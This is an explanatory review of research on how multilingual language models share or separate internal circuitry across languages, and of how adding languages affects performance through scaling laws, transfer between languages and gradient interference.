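# Shared and language-specific circuitry in multilingual language models

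## What it means for languages to share circuitry

A multilingual language model, such as those in the BLOOM and Qwen families, handles text in several languages with one set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Like any language model, it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one by combining text from many languages in chosen proportions (the training mixture) and training a single network to predict all of it. The proportions are rarely equal. English makes up most of Llama 2's training text, for instance, and many languages contribute only a trace. Covering more languages with a model of fixed size can lower its performance in each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

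Training scores only the network's predictions, so it doesn't determine whether the network uses the same components for different languages. Given enough capacity, a network with separate systems for Spanish and English verbs could score as well as a network with one system for both. Researchers therefore have to examine trained models, and their findings can seem contradictory. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts earlier evidence of language-specific representations with earlier evidence that training carries over between languages with no obvious surface similarity. Part of the confusion comes from the word "share", which covers several different findings. Here, shared circuitry means internal components that do the same causal work in two or more languages.

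### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, whose design is the subject of a 2024 review by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

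Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted combination of the vectors it finds there, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. In the standard version, each neuron compares the stream with a stored pattern and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how strongly the pattern matched. For one position, then:

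stream after the layer = stream before + sum of head outputs + sum of (neuron activation × that neuron's output vector)

After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because the layers only add to the stream, the logit of a token such as "has" is (normalization steps aside) a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. Researchers can therefore measure how much a single head raised the logit of "has" relative to that of "have". A circuit is the set of heads, neurons and connections that together produce a behaviour such as scoring "has" above "have".

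### Two extreme designs and the ground between them

A multilingual model could in principle be a set of monolingual models, with different attention heads and neurons for Spanish and English. Switching off the Spanish components would then leave its English intact, and training it on more Spanish text would not improve its English.

The opposite design is one procedure with language-specific input and output stages. Early layers convert words from any language into a common internal form, middle layers work on that form, and late layers convert the result into words in the output language. Damaging the middle layers would impair all languages similarly, and a middle-layer state copied from a Spanish run into an English run would keep its meaning.

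Trained models seem to fall between the two. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a trained decomposition to identify features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a recognisable property. It then measured how evenly each layer's features responded to the different languages. Early and late layers were mostly language-specific, and the middle layers were mostly multilingual. Circuits for determiners, words like "the", stayed largely language-specific. The same pattern across layers appeared in a GPT-2 model whose training text was one quarter each French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so the pattern does not require English to dominate the training text. The paper calls the shared middle a "fundamental architectural property", but one balanced model with four languages is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

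*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes another kind of mixture, with no clean boundary between layers. Ranking parameters by their importance to each language gave a dominant core that mattered to all of them, plus smaller sets that mattered more to one. English and French overlapped more with each other than either did with Chinese. The study measured how well the model's states predicted brain activity in native speakers, not how well the model wrote, but it suggests a useful way to think of language-specific parts, as adjustments to a shared computation rather than a separate stream for each language.

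### Probing, ablation and activation patching

If an English sentence begins "The executive that embarrassed", the verb after the relative clause has to be "has", not "have". If the subject is "executives", the verb has to be "have". The network therefore has to carry the subject's number from the noun to the verb.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from a model's internal states. The researcher collects states from many sentences of both kinds, trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the states contain enough information to recover the subject's number.

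Ablation tests whether a model depends on a component. The researcher switches the component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model still picks the right verb.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on the sentence with "executive" (the clean run) and stores its states, then runs it on the sentence with "executives" (the corrupted run) and overwrites one state, say the output of one attention head, with the stored version. The later layers recompute from there. If "has" now gains on "have", that head carries something that matters to the choice. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, express the effect as a fraction:

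recovery = (patched gap − corrupted gap) ÷ (clean gap − corrupted gap)

The gap is the logit of the form that fits the clean sentence minus the logit of the competing form. If the gap is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching one head in the corrupted run raises it to 0, then that head alone restores half of the difference between the two runs.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) applied patching to sentences of this type in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In early layers, the state that affected the verb was at the position of the subject noun. At layer 13, attention moved the information to the last position, and head 7 of that layer had the largest effect of any head. Its outputs separated singular from plural along a single direction. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's feed-forward block responded to that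 direction, promoting "are" and "were" when its activation was positive and "is" and "has" when it was negative.

A probe could not have established this. The residual stream keeps any information that no layer removes, and the number of a noun can usually be recovered from its token vector before the model has computed anything. The probe is also trained, and may learn to rely on cues that do not affect the network's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties such as tense and subject number about equally well whether or not the model's training task had required them.

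Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, made the same point in a setting where the right answer is fully known. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could estimate each position's nesting depth, but removing the directions the depth probe relied on barely affected accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. In a small subject-verb agreement task, cutting the link from subject to verb similarly reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. These models are tiny. Further tests also indicated that the decodable directions do feed the attention pattern, so it is more accurate to call them unnecessary in the form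 the probe found than unused.

The mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects behaviour also appears in standard language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for truthfulness into features. Features selected partly for their activity flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as those best aligned with the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. Patching some middle-layer states flipped the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

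Interventions also have weaknesses. Setting a component to zero can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. If an ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing. Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, and other components may already perform the same computation. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports ablations in a GPT-2 model in which removing any single circuit did little harm to subject-verb agreement, perhaps because several circuits computed the subject's number in parallel.

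### Four senses of sharing

The weakest claim is that two languages use the same weights. This is true of any dense model, meaning one in which every token passes through every attention head and feed-forward block. The vectors for individual tokens are a partial exception, since the vector for a Chinese character is used only when that character occurs. The architecture alone is enough to establish this kind of sharing, but it doesn't distinguish between the two extreme designs, because the same matrices can contain neurons that stay near zero in every language but one.

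A stronger claim is that the same components are active. Zhang and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", along with Chinese equivalents. They counted how often each attention head contributed substantially, and the counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72. Some of that correlation could come from heads that are active whatever the task, so they also compared the English sentences with an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. The correlation between those two tasks was lower, at 0.48.

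Showing that languages share circuitry in this sense requires such a control, followed by an intervention to confirm that the shared heads matter. Zhang and colleagues patched the heads and found that they served the same functions in both languages. Low overlap also needs a baseline. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* found hardly any overlap in GPT-2 small between the circuit for the number of a subject and the circuit for the number of the noun that a pronoun refers to, although both circuits are for English and are in the same block. If a network uses largely separate circuits for such closely related tasks within one language, low overlap between two languages need not mean that it has a module for each.

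Two languages can also share an internal signal, so that a state formed in one has the same effect in the other. Probes are especially misleading here, because a probe for subject number might succeed in English and another in Spanish while the two rely on unrelated directions. Showing that the signal is shared requires a transfer test. Ferrando and Costa-jussà ran one by taking the number direction they had found with English sentences and adding it to the output of the same head while Gemma 2B processed Spanish. Spanish verbs that should have been singular came out plural. Subtracting the direction turned plurals into singulars. The model's other leading candidates for the next word mostly stayed the same, so the intervention is unlikely to have just disrupted the model. In the newer Gemma 2 2B the effect was less complete, with a full flip only for plural subjects. English and Spanish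 are also close relatives, so the result is little evidence about more distant pairs such as English and Korean.

Finally, two languages can rely on the same algorithm in different components. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small, an English model, with a separately trained Chinese model of the same architecture. Both solved the "Susan and Mary" task by detecting the repeated name, suppressing attention to it, and copying the remaining name. The attention heads responsible were in different places, and each model had one type of head that the other lacked. To support a claim like this, researchers have to work out what each component does and how the components connect. They can't rely on position, because head 3 of layer 5 in one network has no relation to head 3 of layer 5 in another.

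If separate training on English and Chinese yields the same algorithm twice, then two modules inside one multilingual model could also learn the same algorithm separately, and their behaviour would look like that of a single shared procedure. Similar behaviour in two languages is thus compatible with the bundle of monolingual models. Only the claims about active components and transferable signals, when backed by interventions, establish shared circuitry as defined above.

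### Languages as a natural experiment

Languages provide a natural experiment inside a single network. A sentence and its translation have nearly the same meaning in different forms, so researchers can compare them to see which internal states change with the form. Linguists can also estimate typological distance, or how much the grammars of two languages differ, which lets researchers test whether circuits overlap more when grammars are more alike.

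Gidi and colleagues put the same prompt frame, modeled on "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", into each of 29 languages and patched attention heads in models from five families. Verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages and stay the same in four, at least in the contrasts tested. English falls between, since the verb changes in "she speaks" but not in "I speak" or "they speak". English can therefore serve as its own control, because script, vocabulary and amount of training text stay constant while the need for agreement varies.

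Most comparisons are less tidy, because languages differ in much besides grammar.

The most obvious problem is unequal training data. A circuit that looks different in a language with little training text may be a badly learned version of the shared one. In Zhang and colleagues' past-tense task, Qwen2-0.5B ranked the right verb first for 58% of English prompts and 26% of Chinese ones, so comparing its circuits partly means comparing a task it does fairly well with one it does poorly. One remedy is to train on equal amounts of text in each language, as with the four-language GPT-2. Another is to analyse only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as Gidi and colleagues did, but this leaves its failures unexamined.

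Script and tokenization distort comparisons between languages. Languages that use the same alphabet have many tokens in common, and some overlap between French and English may come from those shared tokens. A word that is one token in English may be four in another language, so the positions no longer line up and the model determines a verb ending at a different point. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Gemma partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many whole non-English words, and they discarded every word that was still split into pieces. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose competing forms differ in the last token. Both filters make patching cleaner but bias the sample towards words with convenient tokenizations.

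Loanwords and names can also give a false impression of shared circuitry. "Hotel" is the same string in English, Spanish and German, so an attention head that only copies strings will seem to work across languages without any common representation of meaning. Translated text in the training corpus is another possible confound. Web pages often exist in several languages, sometimes side by side, and a model can learn from such pairs that two words correspond. Alignment between languages might then come from these pairs, and not from the more interesting possibility that similar structure led training to a common solution. This is less of a concern for models trained separately, like the English and Chinese pair above.

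These confounds also tend to occur together. French is closer to English than Chinese is in grammar, alphabet and borrowed vocabulary, so grammar and spelling could explain the greater English-French overlap in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* about equally well.

### The task-diversity argument

How far languages share circuitry bears on an older argument that training on diverse tasks favours general procedures. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when a trained network would itself run an optimizer, an internal search for outputs that score well on some objective. Their toy model gives training a fixed amount P of selection effort and an environment with N kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. Building a general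 search ability of strength x uses f(x) of that effort and helps with every task, while the remaining effort is divided among the N tasks for special-case tuning. Each task therefore receives (P − f(x))/N + x, and as N grows the general ability dominates. They also argue that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a general procedure saves the most space where details vary widely but high-level features are shared. Human languages fit that description rather well, so researchers can use them to observe one step of the argument, from diverse tasks to a general procedure, in existing models. They do not test the further step to an optimizer, since a circuit for verb agreement does not perform a search. The toy model, which Hubinger and colleagues say makes questionable simplifications, also assumes tasks with no policy in common, whereas languages overlap. Small-scale experiments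 support the step from diverse tasks to a general procedure, with qualifications. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers consistently moved from memorizing towards generalizing as the number of training tasks rose. Across 480 small models in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the number of tasks and how widely they differed both mattered, and models that had seen only a narrow range generalized poorly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) adds representational capacity as a factor. By analogy, a hundred closely related languages might push a network towards one procedure less than a dozen distant ones would, and a network with spare capacity might keep separate modules that a smaller one has no room for.

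## How adding languages costs performance

How much performance each language loses to the curse of multilinguality depends partly on how much the languages share. If a multilingual model were a bundle of monolingual models, every new language would take capacity from the others, whereas if its languages used one common procedure, a new one would need little more than its own vocabulary and a few adjustments. The performance lost when a language is added is therefore a rough measure of shared circuitry, which researchers can obtain without patching attention heads. The losses are evidence against a complete bundle, but they don't rule out most designs between these two extremes.

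### Transfer first, then dilution

The name comes from Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), who introduced the model XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. XLM-R learned to fill in hidden words in text from 100 languages. To measure how the number of languages affects performance, they also trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. They tested these models on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, mostly in languages with little training text. Adding more languages then lowered accuracy, which averaged 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They explained that adding languages helps at first because training on one language can improve performance in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer, but eventually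 leaves too little capacity for each language.

When a training run of fixed length covers more languages, it also has fewer steps for each one, so a shortage of capacity is not the only possible explanation for the drop in performance. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) separated several of the factors by training more than 10,000 small models covering over 250 languages. They varied the amount of text in the target language, the amount of text in other languages, the similarity of those languages to the target, and model size.

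For a language with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped about as much as enlarging its own dataset by up to a third. The gain depended on how similar the languages were in syntax, and overlap in vocabulary added only a little. Languages with plenty of text consistently did worse in multilingual models. With larger datasets, adding text in other languages began to harm low-resource languages too, which Chang and colleagues attribute to limited capacity. None of their models had more than 45 million parameters, though, so one would expect capacity to be limited.

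### A scaling law for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost over a much wider range of sizes. They carried out 774 training runs with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using a web corpus that covers more than 400 languages. About 120 of the runs address the curse directly, with mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal proportions. The outcome is the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next. Longpre and colleagues then fitted a scaling law, a formula that estimates the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

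L(K, N, D_t) = L_∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D_t^β

- L is the loss on one target language, and L_∞ is the floor that remains however large the model and the dataset become.
- K is the number of languages in the mixture.
- N is the number of parameters, and D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the capacity term and the data term.
- α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.
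- φ determines how quickly the demand for capacity rises with the number of languages.
- ψ does the same for the demand for data. A negative ψ means that text in other languages partly replaces text in the target language.

With one language, both powers of K equal 1 and the formula reduces to the standard monolingual law. Fitting the formula to all the languages together gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, and it accounted for at least 87% of the variation in loss. Separate fits for eight languages gave similar values.

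Suppose a developer doubles the number of languages but keeps the model size and the amount of text per language the same. The capacity term is multiplied by 2^0.11, an increase of about 8%, and the data term by 2^−0.04, a decrease of about 3%. Whether the total loss rises depends on the relative sizes of the two terms beforehand, so the loss could fall for a model that is large for its dataset.

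To keep the capacity term constant, the model has to grow from N to some N′ for which

A·(2K)^φ / N′^α = A·K^φ / N^α, and so N′/N = 2^(φ/α).

Longpre and colleagues do not report α for this fit, but they report that quadrupling the number of languages requires a model 1.4 times as large. Since 4^0.24 ≈ 1.4, φ/α is about 0.24, and doubling the number of languages requires 2^0.24 ≈ 1.18 times as many parameters. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a shorter account under the same title, gives the same 18% increase in parameters, together with 66% more text in total. Each language then has 17% less text than before, and transfer makes up the difference.

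Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the joint model needs about 1.96 times the original compute. Training a second model of the original size for the new languages would double the total, so the joint model saves hardly any compute. It does save parameters, since it needs 1.18 times the original number and two models would need twice as many.

If a network of N parameters were K separate monolingual models of N/K parameters each, the capacity term for each language would be A/(N/K)^α = A·K^α/N^α, so φ would equal α and the ratio φ/α would be 1. If the languages shared everything and never interfered, the term would not depend on K and the ratio would be 0. The fitted ratio of 0.24 is much closer to full sharing. In a 50-language model, each language does about as well on this term as it would with 39% of the parameters to itself, compared with 2% if the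 model were split into 50 equal modules.

This is decent evidence against the complete bundle, but it has two caveats. First, N includes the vocabulary table, which holds one vector for each of about 64,500 tokens. This table takes up roughly nine tenths of all parameters in the smallest model and about 7% in the 2-billion-parameter model. Languages with a common alphabet use many of the same vectors, so some of the saving in small models may come from shared spelling. Second, the larger mixtures include different kinds of languages. Several of the four-language mixtures are entirely western European, while the 50-language one includes Samoan and Oromo. Sampling all languages equally repeats the scarce text in such languages many times, and this version of the law doesn't account for repetition.

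Developers often have a fixed total budget of text to divide among languages. If they divide it equally, D_t is D_tot/K, and the data term becomes B·K^(ψ+β)/D_tot^β. The published figures imply a β of roughly 0.15, so the exponent on K is about 0.11, and the data term grows with the number of languages about as fast as the capacity term. A drop in performance under a fixed budget may therefore come as much from having less text per language as from having less capacity per language, and studies that keep the total constant can't separate the two effects.

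### Which languages help and which harm

Longpre and colleagues also asked which languages make good partners. For a given pair, they compared a monolingual model in the target language with a bilingual model that drew half of its text from the target and half from a source language. Let d be the number of tokens the monolingual model had processed, and σ the number the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss on the target. The bilingual transfer score is then

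score = (2d − σ) / d.

They set d at 42 billion tokens, for models with 2 billion parameters. A score of zero means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens. Half of those were in the target language, as many as the monolingual model had used, so the other half neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means the bilingual model needed less text in the target language because it also trained on the source language, and a score of 1 would mean that source-language tokens were as useful as target-language tokens. A negative score indicates interference, which means that training on one language harmed performance in another.

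Pairs written in the same script average −0.23, and pairs in different scripts average −0.39. Both averages are negative, so a typical partner does harm even when it uses the same alphabet. On the scale of the formula, −0.23 corresponds to about 94 billion tokens in total, which is some 12% more target text than the monolingual model needed. The figure for different scripts is about 20%. (The published scores are normalised, so these conversions are approximate.)

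Some pairs do much better than the averages. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main matrix. Urdu and Pashto, however, show negative transfer with every other language. The benefit isn't always mutual. French and Spanish help each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi do not, and across all pairs the score in one direction is almost uncorrelated with the score in the other.

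Longpre and colleagues infer from the effect of script that shared spelling and word fragments are a primary route for transfer, more so than grammar. If so, much of the benefit could arise in the early and late layers, where the network reads and writes tokens, and less in the middle layers. But Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that syntax mattered and vocabulary overlap added little. Comparing averages doesn't separate the effect of script from the effects of grammar and borrowed vocabulary.

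Most of the scores in the matrix are also predictions. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, using the results of continuing to train a multilingual model on a single language. The estimates were good on held-out pairs, but those pairs all came from ten languages with a fair amount of text, so the scores for Urdu and Pashto are extrapolations well beyond the tested languages.

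In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) found that unrelated languages affected each other even less. They grouped 23 languages into five families and trained more than 100 models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed the Romance languages at a fifth or a half of the training text and varied how the rest was split between Germanic and Slavic, which hardly changed the Romance loss. But when they assigned languages to groups at random, so that both groups contained Indic languages, more text for one group lowered the other's loss.

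One study concluded that a language family's loss depends on its own share p of the text and not on what makes up the rest. In the study's law, the loss is proportional to p^−γ, where γ ranges from 0.068 for Germanic to 0.131 for Indic. Halving a family's share therefore raises its loss by about 5% for Germanic and 10% for Indic.

The results of He and colleagues disagree with ATLAS about the effect of model size. Their exponent γ did not change with model size, so a smaller share of the training data raised loss by the same proportion in large models as in small ones. In ATLAS, the relative penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, and harmful transfer, such as from English to Chinese, also moved closer to zero. But He and colleagues tested a narrower range of sizes, and their law can't hold without limit. It multiplies the whole loss by p^−γ, including the floor that remains however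 large the model, so a language family with half of an unlimited supply of text would always do worse than one with all of it.

The other disagreement is over whether individual partner languages matter. On mixtures left out of the fitting, the family-based law of He and colleagues explained 70% of the variation. The full ATLAS law, which has separate terms for the most important source languages, explained 82%, but without those terms it did slightly worse than the family-based law. So language families account for much of the variation, and specific partners account for some of the rest.

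### Apparent counterexamples

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, added languages one at a time and saw no significant drop in performance. They took educational web pages in English, had a language model translate them into French, German and Spanish, and trained four models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Each model processed 515 billion tokens. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on a set of benchmarks.

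| Training languages | English | French | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 54.56 | – | – |
| English, French | 54.86 | 39.80 | – |
| English, French, German | 54.39 | 38.59 | 37.09 |
| English, French, German, Spanish | 54.58 | 38.53 | 37.58 |

English accuracy held steady even though English fell from all of the training text to less than a quarter of it. This is weaker evidence against the dilution account than it first appears, because the English corpus contained only 63 billion tokens. The English-only model was trained on the same pages about eight times, and the four-language model slightly less than twice, so adding languages mostly reduced repetition of the English text. Conditions were also very favourable to sharing, because the French and German pages were translations of the English ones and the model could learn the same facts from them in a related language with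 the same alphabet.

French lost 1.2 points when German was added to the mixture, a drop that Wang and colleagues don't count as significant. With only one training run per mixture, there is no good way to tell whether it is. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than loss, and the models scored close to chance on some of these tests. Under the ATLAS law, going from one language to four raises the capacity term by about 16%, and a change of that size could easily fail to show up on benchmarks of this kind. The four-language result is evidence against the idea that every added language noticeably reduces accuracy, but it is compatible with a mild curse of multilinguality. Wang and colleagues also note that they tested only four major European languages.

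A mathematical result bears on whether the curse is inevitable. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, ask how many dimensions a vector space needs in order to represent every concept in every one of L languages. They set three conditions:

- Within each language, concepts have the same ranking of similarities as in a common reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" there, then "Hund" is closer to "Katze" than to "bellen".
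- Each word is closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, in any language.
- No two words share a point, and a minimum separation applies that does not shrink as languages are added.

The required number of dimensions grows only in proportion to the logarithm of L. The proof that this many are enough works by construction. Take the vector z for a concept, of length 1, append a short block of extra dimensions holding a vector u for the language, of length r, and rescale the result to length 1. With cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, two words for concepts c and d in languages ℓ and m have the similarity

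(cos(z_c, z_d) + r²·cos(u_ℓ, u_m)) / (1 + r²).

Within one language the second cosine is 1, so the similarity is a rescaled version of the similarity between the concepts, and the ranking doesn't change. For translations the first cosine is 1, and they are closer together than any two different concepts as long as the language vectors are similar enough to one another. For example, with r = 1, a similarity of 0.4 between two concepts, and a similarity of 0.8 between two language vectors, translations have a similarity of 0.9, different concepts in the same language 0.7, and different concepts in different languages 0.6.

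The size of the extra block depends on how many language vectors it must hold, if all of them must be fairly similar but still distinct. The number of points that fit on a sphere at a fixed minimum angle grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues calculate that as few as 30 extra dimensions could accommodate 7,000 languages. That would be about 1.4% of the width of the 2-billion-parameter model in ATLAS.

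The theorem contradicts the folk explanation that representations of many languages don't fit into one space. It is compatible with ATLAS, because the theorem counts the dimensions of a finished arrangement of points, while ATLAS counts the parameters a network needs to learn its task. A network also has to store which strings belong to which concept, and every added language brings more strings. It has to inflect verbs and order words as well, which the three conditions leave out. The construction also assumes that all languages have the same concepts in the same arrangement. Bafna and colleagues infer that the observed curse must result from real data and training conditions. In a small empirical study, they saw degradation that was milder under favourable conditions. Their inference seems right for representations of single concepts, but the proof doesn't show that training would find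 the arrangement, or that grammar would need equally few dimensions.

Pixel language models process text as images of writing, so they have no vocabulary table. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian, then trained versions of the same size on 8 and 16 languages. They kept the amount of text per language constant, so the original four lost no training data. Performance on those four languages was still lower in the 16-language model than in the 4-language model on all five benchmarks. The curse of multilinguality can therefore occur even when languages don't share a limited vocabulary and adding more doesn't reduce the training text for each.

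The choice of additional languages mattered surprisingly little. Kesen and colleagues made one 8-language model by adding Spanish, Danish, Finnish and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, and another by adding Korean, Thai, Greek and Arabic, each in a script new to the model. Performance on the original languages fell by about the same amount in both models on four of the five benchmarks. These models have no shared tokens, so the result fits the view that the advantage of a common script in ATLAS comes largely from shared tokens. The evidence is weak, however, because there was only one run per version.

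A 307-million-parameter model trained on the same 16 languages recovered the losses and beat the small 4-language model on every benchmark. This is consistent with the direction of the ATLAS law, under which four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters, and this model had 3.6 times as many. Adding languages may still reduce performance at the larger size, though. Larger models are usually better anyway, and Kesen and colleagues did not train a 307-million-parameter model on four languages, which might have beaten the 16-language one.

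### Conflict and crowding

Two languages can harm each other through weights that both of them use. Training adjusts each weight a little at a time, in the direction that most reduces the loss. The gradient is the list of these directions, one number per weight, with the sign reversed. In a multilingual model, each step follows the sum of the gradients for the languages in the current batch. If g_s is the gradient for Swahili, g_e the gradient for English and η the size of the step, the Swahili loss changes by approximately

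−η·(g_s·g_s + g_s·g_e).

The first product is always positive and reduces the Swahili loss. The second is also positive when the English and Swahili gradients point in similar directions, so English text helps Swahili. If the gradients conflict, the second product is negative, and the English part of the step cancels some of the reduction in loss.

If a network has two weights, and the Swahili gradient g_s is (2, 1) while the English gradient g_e is (−1, 1), then g_s · g_s is 5 and g_s · g_e is −1, so Swahili improves by four units instead of five. If the batch contains enough English to make g_e six times as large, g_s · g_e becomes −6 and the Swahili loss rises, so the same conflict does more harm to the language with less text.

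Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) systematically studied this kind of interference in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*. Earlier work had mostly reported harm to languages with a lot of text, but they found that interference also hurt performance on low-resource languages. They also found language-specific parameters inside models meant to share everything across languages, and identified these as a potential cause of the interference. To reduce it, they gave each language some layers of its own.

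Gradients can conflict early in training without reducing the model's final performance. A network with enough capacity can reach weights that suit two languages, perhaps by assigning them different neurons. Once a neuron is inactive on English text, English contributes nothing to the gradient of its weights, so the languages no longer conflict there. But English can no longer use that neuron. If the network is small, each language gets fewer neurons than it could have used, and performance suffers even though the gradients no longer conflict.

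The same loss of performance can therefore arise in two ways. Shared components may be a compromise between languages that need different things from them, or separate components may each be too small. The ATLAS law implies an effective capacity of 39% for a 50-language model, which fits both explanations. A network could share about 38% of its capacity among all the languages and divide the rest into 50 private modules. Another could share every component and lose the equivalent of 61% of its capacity to conflict. The first network would have to change its split between shared and private capacity as languages were added to follow the fitted curve, but training might well produce that change.

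Enlarging the model or removing languages helps in both cases, so these remedies don't distinguish them either. A larger model has more room for separate modules and can also satisfy conflicting demands more easily.

One ATLAS result is hard to explain if adding languages harms a model only while those languages compete. Longpre and colleagues took 2-billion-parameter models trained on 420 languages, continued training each on a single language, and compared them with models trained on that language from the start. The models with multilingual training did better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. By then, other languages had long since stopped competing for capacity or affecting weight updates. Longpre and colleagues don't explain the result. Components formed during multilingual training may be hard to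 reassign, or the training schedule may have disadvantaged the continued run.

Measurements of internal states can narrow the possible explanations, though they don't always track performance. As Kesen and colleagues added languages to their small pixel models, the final-layer states of translated sentences became less alike, which suggests that the languages' representations were diverging as accuracy fell. In the large model, accuracy recovered, but alignment between translations improved only in the intermediate layers.

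Gradient conflict is more informative when researchers measure it separately for each component. Gradients from two languages can conflict at a weight only if that weight affects the loss in both languages. Strong conflict at an attention head means that both languages depend on the head but their gradients would change it in different ways. If only one language produces gradients at a neuron, the neuron is specific to that language and hurts the others only by taking up capacity they could have used.

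## What makes a model share during training

Researchers can tell from a trained network that two languages use the same attention heads, but not why training led to this. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing about the training and check whether the amount of sharing changes. This is difficult with real languages because they differ in many ways at once.

An artificial second language avoids the problem. The researcher copies English and gives every token in the copy a new number, so that "dog" might be token 812 in the original and token 2,860 in the copy. The vectors for both tokens start random, so nothing in the input shows that they stand for the same word. The two languages have identical grammar, meanings and word frequencies but no tokens in common. If the trained network still treats them alike, shared vocabulary can't be the reason.

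### Shared vocabulary and shared structure

The design came out of a dispute about multilingual BERT, a model that learned to fill in hidden words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. After further training on English examples of a task, it could often do the same task in other languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) examined how much this transfer depends on word pieces that occur in both languages. An English-only BERT depended on them heavily. It got worse at finding names in foreign text as the overlap shrank, and it found almost none in other scripts. Shared word pieces may therefore also have linked the languages in the multilingual model.

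K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested this by creating "Fake-English", a copy of English Wikipedia with every character code shifted by a large constant. They trained each BERT model on two languages, then trained it further on the inference benchmark XNLI in English or Fake-English only. They tested each model in its other language, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

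| Tested in | Accuracy after English training | Accuracy after Fake-English training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Removing every common word piece lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. In a second task, finding names, only Russian among the three languages dropped significantly, by about 3 points.

Word order mattered much more. When K and colleagues randomly swapped word pieces during pretraining, the heaviest shuffling lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. Pretraining on random words in their natural frequencies lowered accuracy to roughly chance. However, shuffled text presumably produces a worse model of any language, so part of the drop may be unrelated to sharing.

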